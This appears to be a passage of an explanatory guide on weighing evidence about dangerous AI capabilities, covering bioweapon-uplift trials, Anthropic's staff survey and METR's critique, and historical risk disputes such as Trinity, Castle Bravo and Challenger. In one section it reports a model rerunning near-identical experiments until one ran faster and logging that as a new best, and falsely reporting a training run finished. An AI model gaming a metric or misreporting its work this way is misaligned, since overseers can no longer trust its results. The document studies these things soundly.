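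But the groups were too small to measure the result that precisely. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the ratio for Opus 4 would have been 2.8, and the uncertainty in the control group's score was five times that 2.5-point difference. The ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 4.4, by a rough calculation that assumes the errors in the two groups' scores are independent.

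Anthropic concluded that the result was close enough to the threshold that it couldn't rule out the danger. Other evidence also worried the company. Deloitte's experts questioned the model for three days and thought it substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process, although it still made errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections, including filters against dangerous biological requests and better security against theft, while Sonnet 4 kept the ordinary protections. It called the stronger protections precautionary and provisional, and said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

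OpenAI reasoned in much the same way when it paused some of its work on Astra before it knew how well the model could hack. It found out within a month, because testers can safely try a browser attack on their own machines and see whether it works. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment with a biological weapon, so a company may have to act on a "cannot rule out" finding for much longer.

If the burden of adding safeguards is small compared with the harm they might prevent, a company should add them even when it thinks the model probably lacks the dangerous capability. Someone who learned only that Anthropic had strengthened its protections could therefore infer that the company took the possibility of danger seriously, but not that it believed the model was dangerous.

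### Two larger trials

Carrying out a plan is much harder than writing one. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked without instruction on harmless tasks that stood in for the skills needed to produce a virus.

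Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant, so they could plausibly be due to chance. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

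In a trial run on computers, Zhang and colleagues had 57 novices work on eight sets of biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. The researchers also had scores on four of the sets from experts who had used only the internet, and novices with AI beat those experts on three.

| Trial | Participants | Type of work | Estimated ratio, with AI to without | 95% range |
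|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Laboratory | 1.4 | 0.74–2.62 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Computer | 4.16 | 2.63–6.87 |

The results don't contradict each other, because the trials tested different steps between an evaluation score and actual harm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* interprets them to mean that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. Someone who cites only the laboratory trial is assuming that laboratory work will remain the main obstacle, while citing only the computer trial means assuming that it isn't.

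### Statistical power

A trial's power is its chance of finding a statistically significant effect if a real effect of a given size exists. Its miss rate for that effect is one minus the power.

Small trials can easily miss large effects. Suppose one person in ten can do a task unaided and AI raises that to four in ten. A trial with ten people in each group would fail to find a statistically significant difference about 71% of the time, by the usual standard. Anthropic learned more from its small groups because Deloitte graded the plans on a scale instead of only passing or failing them.

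Hong and colleagues had far more participants, but very few succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Suppose an expert thought beforehand that AI was equally likely to double the odds or to have no effect. If the expert learned only that the difference was not significant, the probability of a doubling should fall from 50% to

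0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 0.40,

or 40%. If the rival possibility were a tripling, it should fall to 22%. "No significant effect" is fairly good evidence against a large benefit in this trial and poor evidence against a moderate one.

### Why experts read the laboratory trial differently

Some experts took the result to confirm that tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain by doing laboratory work, is a serious barrier. The trial gives them some support. Participants who used AI more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, also assumes that an untrained person more often lacks skill than knowledge.

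Others replied that the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested this explanation with the participants' notebooks and conversations. On one task, the notebooks showed that only 29 people in the AI group had used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The original analysis had recorded 56 people as choosing the right materials, and because only 12 of them succeeded, the problem looked like a lack of manual skill. Counting only the 29, the success rate for the manual work may have been as high as 41% instead of 21%. The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes.

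Their finding gives Ruth a reason not to apply the 2025 result to her company's new model. Hong and colleagues themselves caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate. But the finding doesn't prove that a new trial would show a large effect, since people who received better advice might still have failed at the lab work.

The experts also disagree about how much skill an attacker needs. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined amateur can succeed, but not how many others tried and failed.

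Finally, people differ over who should bear the burden of proof. The range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes both no benefit and a doubling. A scientist deciding whether to announce a discovery would correctly say that the trial hadn't shown a benefit, while a safety officer deciding whether to remove a safeguard would correctly say that it hadn't ruled out a doubling.

### When the threshold moves

As with the threshold for automated research, experts who agree about a result can still disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. In May 2026, the company changed it to cover AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. To meet the new threshold, a model must let a well-resourced team do, from start to finish, work that would otherwise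 require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report applied the new wording. According to The Next Web, it says that the company's models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but don't meet the new threshold. Suppose two biologists agree that a model would save a team of such attackers six months of work, but that the team would still need to hire a specialist. If six months counts as significant help, the model meets the old threshold but not the new one, so the official answer can change even though the biologists' beliefs about biology stay the same.

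Although a model must now be able to do more before the wording applies, the revision is stricter in covering less severe disasters. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February described this threat as damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, while the current policy includes weapons with effects comparable to the pandemic's.

Anthropic says the change makes the threshold better track the threat it is concerned about. That is a legitimate reason, since a badly worded threshold can trigger burdensome measures for a harmless model and miss a dangerous one. Zvi accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, but thinks the bar for doing so should be much higher, especially when a model is about to cross the threshold. Setting a threshold in advance is meant to bind people who will later be in a hurry to release a model and good at finding reasons to do it. An employee who hears that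 a model is "below the threshold" should check which version of the threshold that refers to.

People can also agree that a model is below a threshold but disagree about how strong the evidence is. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 thought Anthropic was probably right that the model didn't meet the new threshold. But they noted that this conclusion relied mostly on the judgement of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check. An employee could agree that the model probably lacks the capability and still reasonably object that the company hadn't ruled it out.

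### Reading a pass, a fail and an inconclusive result

If a model scores below the threshold for a dangerous capability, an employee should become less confident that it has the capability, especially if the test was thorough. If the test would miss a real capability only 5% of the time, someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the model had it should now think the chance is about 5%. If the test would miss it 40% of the time, the same person may still reasonably put the chance at about 30%. The result applies only to the model and tools that the company tested, so a later version with better tools needs a new test.

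A model fails the evaluation if it scores at or above the line, but a fail is convincing evidence of danger only if few harmless models also fail. If an employee initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and the test catches 95% of dangerous models and gives a false alarm for 5% of harmless ones, a fail raises that chance to 68%. If leaked answers raise the false alarm rate to 30%, a fail raises it to only 26%. In both cases, the company may have to act at once if its policy requires stronger safeguards at that score.

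The result is inconclusive, although Ruth's company recorded it as a pass. Without the crashes, the score might have reached the threshold, and without the leaked answers, it might have been much lower. The result gives Ruth little reason to change her earlier view much, and no reason to treat the model as cleared. She can be much more confident that the company hasn't ruled the capability out than that the model has it. Hanna could agree with that, since she doesn't take the score at face value either.

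## How much can a company's poll of its own staff show?

When a company's tests stop giving clear results, it can ask employees who use the model every day. Anthropic did this in February 2026, before it released Claude Opus 4.6. At the time, its safety policy set a threshold at the point where a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. A model that capable might speed up AI progress so much that the company could no longer assess and control the risks.

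By then, Anthropic's tests of research ability were mostly saturated, meaning the model scored too high for them to show that it fell short of the threshold. In one test, models had to make a piece of machine-learning code run faster. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. Opus 4.6 made it 427 times faster with an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work) and at most 190 times faster with the standard one. On another set of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have helped rule the ability out, and the model scored 0.61.

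Anthropic therefore based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

### The Claude Opus 4.6 survey

Survey respondents judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher in their own field, given three months of improvements to its scaffold and tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers inconsistent with that one, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, each of the five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or, on reflection, judged the model less capable. Anthropic reported the result as 0 of 16. In its risk report later that month, it wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold,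 and it rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low".

Anthropic said its argument that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold was more tenuous than for any earlier model, and it expected that models in the near future could well cross the threshold. The answer also had limited practical consequences. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, the policy would have required a certain level of security, which the model already had, and a written argument that the model would not cause harm by pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic decided to publish such an argument anyway.

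In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi reacted to the use of a staff survey with "Yikes". He agreed with the decision to release the model under its existing safeguards, but thought the system for making such decisions had broken down.

### METR's objections

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines the survey in detail. Anthropic gave METR the questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, neither of which it had published.

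The lowest answer available to staff on the main question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Somebody who was certain that the model couldn't replace a researcher had to choose the same answer as somebody who put the chance at 45%. If all 16 people had put it at 40%, which isn't very low, Anthropic would still have reported 0 of 16. METR suggested adding an answer such as "less than 1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

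METR also thought the survey's wording might have nudged employees towards a reassuring answer. The title included the safety level Anthropic hoped to rule out, and employees read in the opening line that their answers would help decide the matter. The main question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so an employee who answered "likely" was contradicting the company's stated expectation.

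The follow-up conversations could only lower the number of worried answers. Suppose a hundred employees take such a survey, 20 of them think the model meets the threshold, and one person in ten misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Then 26 people answer "likely", 8 of them by mistake. If the company talks only to those 26, it corrects the 8 mistakes and ends up with 18, missing the two worried people who answered "unlikely" by mistake. The bias is small if people only correct their errors, but it could be much larger if they feel pressure to agree with whoever is asking. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in this case and rated the problem minor.

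One of the five never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic counted the answer as a no and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its May 2026 summary, METR treated this as a significant problem with how Anthropic had presented the evidence. To be accurate, Anthropic would have had to report that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and that one gave no direct answer.

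METR found gaps in the rest of the argument too. Even if Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research, a model that ran all the experiments while humans chose the direction could speed up progress enormously. Anthropic assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as weapons development. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it.

Anthropic's response was narrow, as far as METR described it. METR sent a list of its disagreements in March 2026. By late April, METR expected Anthropic to state in the risk report that one person had never answered directly, and that the survey had asked only about "modest" improvements to the scaffold. A second version of METR's review dropped those two criticisms and kept the others. The corrections make the description of the survey more accurate, but they don't make the survey better evidence.

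Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review, because the two organisations were still trying out the process. It requested no redactions. The veto power is a reason to be cautious about a favourable review, since an unfavourable one might never have appeared, but it hardly weakens criticism published with Anthropic's consent.

### What 0 of 16 tells you

Suppose that Anthropic had picked its 16 people at random and that all of them had clearly answered no. If a share *p* of all technical staff think the model meets the threshold, the chance that none of the 16 thinks so is (1 − *p*)¹⁶. This chance falls to 5% when

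*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17.

Anthropic could then have been 95% confident that fewer than about 17% of its technical staff held that view. In a company with a thousand technical staff, up to about 170 people could still disagree with the official finding.

The limit depends on how Anthropic counts the answers:

| Way of counting | Result | Highest plausible share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Missing answer counts as a no | 0 of 16 | 17% |
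| Missing answer left out | 0 of 15 | 18% |
| Missing answer counts as a yes | 1 of 16 | 26% |

On the first answers, before any follow-up, five of 16 people (31%) thought the model met the threshold or soon would.

Anthropic did not choose its respondents at random. It had previously surveyed its heaviest users, and this time it deliberately included people from general research channels and maintenance roles. One reason to include them is that the heaviest users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, so their answers could make the model look more capable than it is. But people who seldom use a model may not know what it can do.

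A bigger random sample would solve only the sampling problem. If Anthropic had asked every employee and all of them had said no, it would have known that none of them thought the model met the threshold, but they could all have been wrong for the same reason. For example, most of them may have used the standard scaffold, with which the model scored less than half its best result on the code test. The 17% is an upper limit on the share of staff who thought the model met the threshold, not on the probability that the model is dangerous.

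### Can people tell how much AI helps them?

METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work, because it had tested this in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools.

The developers expected beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% range of 2% to 39% longer. On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they would have thought it took 80 minutes with AI when it really took 119.

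The slowdown result is out of date. METR began a second trial later in 2025 and reported early results in February 2026. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, although no effect was within the margin of error for both groups. METR thought the real benefit was probably larger, because many developers were by then unwilling to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those in the trial said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. The results therefore probably left out the tasks on which AI helped most.

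The first trial is still good evidence that people can use a tool for hours and be wrong about whether it speeds them up. Anthropic's survey may have a similar problem. Staff estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Some of that spread must come from differences in their work, but some probably comes from guesswork.

The developers' mistake made AI look better than it was. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, they would have been too ready to say that the model could replace a researcher, so their answer of "unlikely" would be more reassuring than it seems. But the staff had a harder task than the developers, because they had to predict what the model could do after three months of improvements to its tools. METR was especially sceptical that people could judge this for a model they had hardly used. The trial therefore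 gives little guidance on which way the staff would err.

### A right conclusion from a weak argument

Despite these objections, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report that the model was automating a dangerous field. With only the evidence in the risk report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

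A calculation with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose an Anthropic employee thought in February that there was a 10% chance that Opus 4.6 met the threshold. She judges that a survey with these flaws would come out at 0 of 16 in 95% of cases if the model fell short, and still in 60% of cases if it didn't. After the result, she should put the chance at

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.066,

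or about 7%. That is too high for an argument that relies on the model's lacking the ability. But she still thinks it 93% likely that the model does lack it, so she can reject the argument and largely accept the conclusion.

By late April, nobody has credibly reported that the model can automate research. Suppose she thinks there was an 80% chance that somebody would have done so by then if it could. Her estimate then falls from 7% to about 1.4%. She now agrees with Anthropic's conclusion, though her opinion of the survey hasn't changed.

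Colleagues may take her criticism of the survey as a claim that the model is dangerous. She can avoid this by giving two estimates, one of how dangerous the model is and one of how much the survey should change anyone's view of that. Her complaint was that the company didn't have enough evidence in February. Later events can't show that it did, though people may say in April that they have proved her wrong. A company can get evidence from months of public use only by releasing the model, so that evidence can't justify the decision to release it.

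### Failures that tests miss

Anthropic asked its staff because, it argued, measuring a model's effect on real research could be more efficient, and eventually more accurate, than building another fixed set of tasks. A test needs a clear question and a way to mark the answer, but much of a researcher's job is deciding what to work on and noticing when something has gone wrong. Staff reported that Opus 4.6 was bad at this part of the job, struggling to change its plans in response to new information and lacking the "taste" to find simple solutions.

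Anthropic gave detailed examples in its April 2026 system card for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. An employee asked the model to write a technical tutorial and twice asked it to check the facts, but still found errors. The model also mistook a training run's target for its progress so far and reported that the run had finished. While trying to make a program faster, it ran about 160 more experiments, most on identical code, until one happened to run faster, and it recorded that time as a new best. A test that counts only the fastest time would have counted this as an improvement.

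Such examples are better evidence than a vote, because people outside the company can judge whether a junior researcher would make the same mistakes. Several Anthropic employees had worked full-time for months on problems like these without solving them, which is a stronger reason than 16 people's predictions to doubt that three months of improvements would fix them.

But Anthropic found the examples by searching internal reports of problems, where successes seldom appear. The examples show that the model was unreliable, and an unreliable assistant can still speed up research a great deal if people can easily check its work.

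Anthropic based its view that Mythos Preview fell short of the threshold mainly on its experience of using the model every day. The official responsible for the safety policy formed this judgement by talking to employees and watching their work, and Anthropic admitted that the basis for it was hard to show to others. An employee in those conversations may reasonably give the judgement a lot of weight, but an outsider has to take it largely on trust.

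### Later surveys

Anthropic surveyed 18 employees about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. This time, Anthropic published the answers without following up on them, though it suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers.

In the first poll, before any follow-up, five of 16 people said that Opus 4.6 met the threshold or soon would. In the second, five of 18 gave similar answers about a much stronger model, so the share fell slightly, from 31% to 28%. The samples are small, and the respondents may have understood the question better the second time, but a poll is a poor warning system if its results don't rise when a model's ability clearly does.

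Anthropic described the answers as consistent with the model being unable to replace a researcher. Zvi objected in *Claude Mythos the System Card* that this was the wrong question. The answers may be just as consistent with a model that can replace one, in which case they are not evidence either way.

Staff also estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic's policy had by then moved to a threshold based on doubling the pace of AI progress, and the company argued that a fourfold productivity gain fell well short of it. Research also needs computing power, which doesn't grow when people write code faster. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace through higher productivity would take a gain roughly ten times as large, or about 40-fold. If progress grows as a fixed power *k* of productivity, then 40ᵏ = 2, so *k* is about 0.19,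 and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of 4^0.19, or about 1.3. Both Anthropic's estimate of how productivity affects progress and its employees' estimates of their own productivity are uncertain, so this result is too.

Anthropic had its own reason to distrust enthusiastic reports. In the first weeks of internal use, some staff claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. When the company looked into each claim, it found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or different in kind. Anthropic acknowledged that checking only the positive claims introduced some bias. Its follow-ups to the Opus 4.6 survey had the same weakness.

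The company concluded that Mythos Preview did not meet the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. In June 2026, Anthropic judged the next version, Mythos 5, to be well below its human engineers in AI research, and METR's testing supported this. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that by August the company rated the risk from automated research "low", up from "very low" in the February report. Anthropic believed that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Zvi noted that many of its engineers were starting to say that AI could fully replace junior employees within several months.

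The August report also included a new test, CoBench, which Zvi describes. It measures how often a model finds the underlying cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved in their own work, excluding those Mythos Preview could reliably handle. Model 2, Anthropic's unreleased internal system, scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model able to fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. That figure is still a judgement, but an employee who thinks it is too high can point to particular problems and explain why a model that solved them would already be dangerous.

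## What do earlier disputes over technical danger teach?

Ruth and her colleagues can't find out before the release which of them is right about the model. Events have settled some older disputes over technical danger, including two about nuclear weapons and one about a space shuttle. It is fairer to judge the people in those disputes by the evidence they had at the time than by whether they turned out to be right, because the outcome doesn't reliably show how carefully someone reasoned.

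### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942, a few physicists met at Berkeley to discuss atomic weapons, and Edward Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen. If the heat made nitrogen nuclei fuse, the energy they released might make the surrounding nitrogen fuse too, and the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became director of the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to Chicago to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men wanted further experiments to confirm that an explosion couldn't set off such a reaction.

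Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, did the calculation himself. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* quotes him as finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". The first atomic bomb exploded in the Trinity test of July 1945 without igniting anything beyond the test site. A year later, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret report.

They reasoned that the fire could spread only if newly heated air produced energy faster than it lost it. Very hot air loses energy mainly because its electrons give off X-rays, which escape through the transparent atmosphere. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three made assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They assumed that two nuclei would react whenever they came close enough to touch, and that every reaction would release as much energy as the most energetic of the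 likely reactions.

They then divided the rate of loss by the rate of production and called the result a safety factor. If it was below 1, the air would burn. The factor stayed above 1 at every temperature, but fell to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees.

The real margin appears to have been wider than 1.6, which would be thin with the whole world at stake. Wiescher and Langanke point out that a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees, and the three physicists thought that reaching the worst temperatures would take a bomb bigger than 1,000 cubic metres. Measurements at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the 1950s also showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than they had assumed.

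Teller asked a good question, although the answer was no. Bethe had excellent grounds for being nearly certain, but he told Horgan that he was completely certain at the Trinity test. That went slightly beyond his evidence, because he had no measurements of the reaction. Even the 1946 report ended with a call for more work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". Compton kept worrying for years. According to Bethe, Compton had never seen the calculations, so his worry was reasonable as long as he had no easy way to get them.

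### Castle Bravo

Eight years later, scientists at the same laboratory got a more ordinary calculation badly wrong. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons (million tons of TNT), but the bomb produced 15. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* explains that the designers did not realise how much the lithium fuel would add to the explosion. They had counted on the lithium-6, which made up 40% of the lithium, and had overlooked a reaction in the rest, which was lithium-7.

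Fallout reached inhabited islands within hours and exposed about 665 islanders to too much radiation. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died.

The designers were less careless than this suggests. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, cite a telegram that Los Alamos sent eleven days before the test. It gave an upper limit for the yield that was unlikely but "should be allowed for in safety considerations", and the actual yield of 15 megatons was within that limit. The head of the scientific group planned for an even larger explosion when he set the safe distance for aircraft, which may have saved lives.

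The planners had allowed for an error in the predicted yield, but the islanders were harmed by a separate mistake about fallout. The commanders had considered the nearest inhabited atolls by name and concluded that no fallout should reach them. Kunkle and Ristvet think fallout would have reached them even at the predicted yield, because a 7-megaton test later that spring produced a cloud of about the same size. They worked for Los Alamos and a US defence agency, so they have some interest in the designers' reputation, but the telegram is good evidence because it dates from before the test.

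An outsider in 1954 would have found it hard to tell which of the laboratory's calculations to trust. Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* quotes a physicist saying that early testers "just did not know how reliable their models and assumptions were". Still, the calculations visibly differed, even before the test, in how they allowed for error. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller only had to show that energy losses exceeded gains, and they overstated the danger wherever a figure was doubtful. The predicted yield of 6 to 7 megatons was a best estimate with no such allowance. But exaggerating the figures can't account for a process nobody has thought of, and the 1946 report acknowledged a "distant" possibility that the air might burn in some other way.

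### The chance that the argument is wrong

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses Castle Bravo to illustrate a problem with very low estimates of risk. When experts put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, they mean that it is one in a billion if their argument is sound. They can't include the chance that the argument has a flaw they haven't noticed, so anyone who relies on the estimate has to add that chance.

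If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The first product is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second is the same calculation for the case where the argument is flawed. Ruth used this formula earlier when she allowed a 10% chance that her company's safety case was wrong.

Take a stated risk of one in a billion, a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The total is

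0.000000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00001,

or about one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the stated risk, and almost all of it comes from the second product. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total. Looking for flaws in the argument could change it a great deal.

Correcting for a possible flaw in the argument matters only when the stated risk is very small. If Ruth's best argument puts the risk at 2%, the same 1% chance of a flaw leaves the total at about 2%.

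Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into three kinds. The theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth without knowing about radioactivity. The theory may be right but the model may leave something out, as when the Bravo designers left out a reaction. Or someone may make a mistake in the calculation, as in 1999, when NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones.

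Some people feared that a particle accelerator at Brookhaven, in New York State, might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. A safety study used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%, far more than the stated risk. The argument did have a flaw. It relied on the survival of planets and stars under natural bombardment by cosmic rays, but nobody would be around to notice if the Earth hadn't survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Two researchers, Tegmark and Bostrom, noticed this only after the accelerator had been running for five years.

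When they repaired the argument, however, they estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year. As with Anthropic's survey of its staff, a flaw in the argument did not make the conclusion false. This is why the formula has a separate term for the risk if the argument is flawed.

### Choosing the numbers

Someone has to choose the figures for the second product, and the answer depends almost entirely on them. The stated risk is one in a billion in every row below.

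| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk of disaster if it is | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 91 million |
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

A worried person could choose the last row and a calm person the third, and neither could easily prove the other wrong.

Studies offer some evidence of how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite one which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. Another found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) uses figures like these to suggest a one in 10 or one in 100 chance of error in the safety assessment of the Large Hadron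 Collider, the accelerator near Geneva. One of the physicists behind that assessment had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.

No physical argument of any complexity can justify 10⁻⁴⁰ as a final estimate, but 11% is too high. Most of the mistakes in the two journals were rounding and copying errors, which rarely overturn a conclusion. Physicists who know that the fate of the Earth depends on their work may also check it more carefully than an author checks a table.

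The risk if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, as Ord and colleagues admit. They suggest working backwards from an acceptable level of risk. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the Geneva accelerator. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people at the time, so the total risk would have to be below about one in 6.5 million. If there were a one in 10,000 chance of a flaw in the safety argument, the accelerator's defenders would have to argue that the risk given a flaw was below 0.15%. This still takes guesswork, since somebody has to pick the 1,000 deaths and the one in 10,000, but it shows people which guess they disagree about.

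The formula raises very low risk estimates because they can be too low by much more than they can be too high. An estimate of one in a billion, for example, can't be too high by more than one in a billion. This answers another worry, that the formula always seems to raise the risk although an unnoticed error could as easily have made the experts too pessimistic. An error could as easily go either way when the stated risk is 40%, but not when it is close to zero.

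The formula doesn't forbid every action, even though nobody can be completely sure that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues argue that because nobody can describe how a dropped pencil would do it, keeping hold of the pencil is just as likely to be fatal. An employee who wants colleagues to take the second product seriously should therefore be able to describe how the harm could happen, as Teller could in 1942.

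A second argument helps only if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. The Geneva physicists argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate. They then argued that even stable ones would be harmless, because otherwise cosmic rays would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument has a 1% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000.

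### The night before *Challenger*

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission traced the accident to a joint in the right booster rocket, where the seals had let hot gas escape. Two rubber-like rings called O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had been worried about these rings for months.

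Much of their worry came from a launch in January 1985, after an exceptional cold spell in Florida. Hot gas had blown past the first O-ring in two joints and reached the second. The engineers calculated that the rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and one of them, Roger Boisjoly, suspected that the cold had made them too stiff to seal quickly. But gas also got past a ring on an October launch at 75°F, so cold couldn't be the whole explanation. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly, say the engineers had asked for the data they needed to find the cause but had not received it.

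On 27 January, forecasters expected 26 to 29°F at launch. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the coldest temperature in their experience. Thiokol's managers agreed at first. After NASA questioned the recommendation, the managers conferred among themselves and approved the launch over the engineers' objections. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, later told the Presidential Commission that the data were "not totally conclusive" but showed "things going in the wrong direction", and that the forecast was far outside their experience.

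On that evidence, Boisjoly could reasonably believe that this launch was considerably more dangerous than earlier ones. He could not have known that it would fail, but he didn't need to know that to recommend waiting for warmer weather.

The NASA officials with the final say had even less information. According to the Presidential Commission, they didn't know about the 53°F recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition. A project manager had decided not to pass the dispute up to them. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

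### The missing flights

Thiokol's engineers sent NASA 13 charts that evening, but none showed temperature and damage together for every flight. The discussion focused on flights with damaged rings, which had happened in both cold and warm weather, so temperature seemed to make little difference. A teaching note from the University of Waterloo uses the case to show what can happen when people judge a trend from only part of the data.

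The undamaged flights change the picture. Investigators had usable records for 23 earlier flights. All four launches below 65°F had damage to the O-rings in these joints, compared with only three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference and the seven damaged flights had fallen at random among the 23, the chance that all four of the coldest would be among them is

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (23 × 22 × 21 × 20) ≈ 0.004,

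or about one in 250. The engineers had named temperature as the likely cause before the accident, so nobody can dismiss this as a pattern that someone went looking for afterwards.

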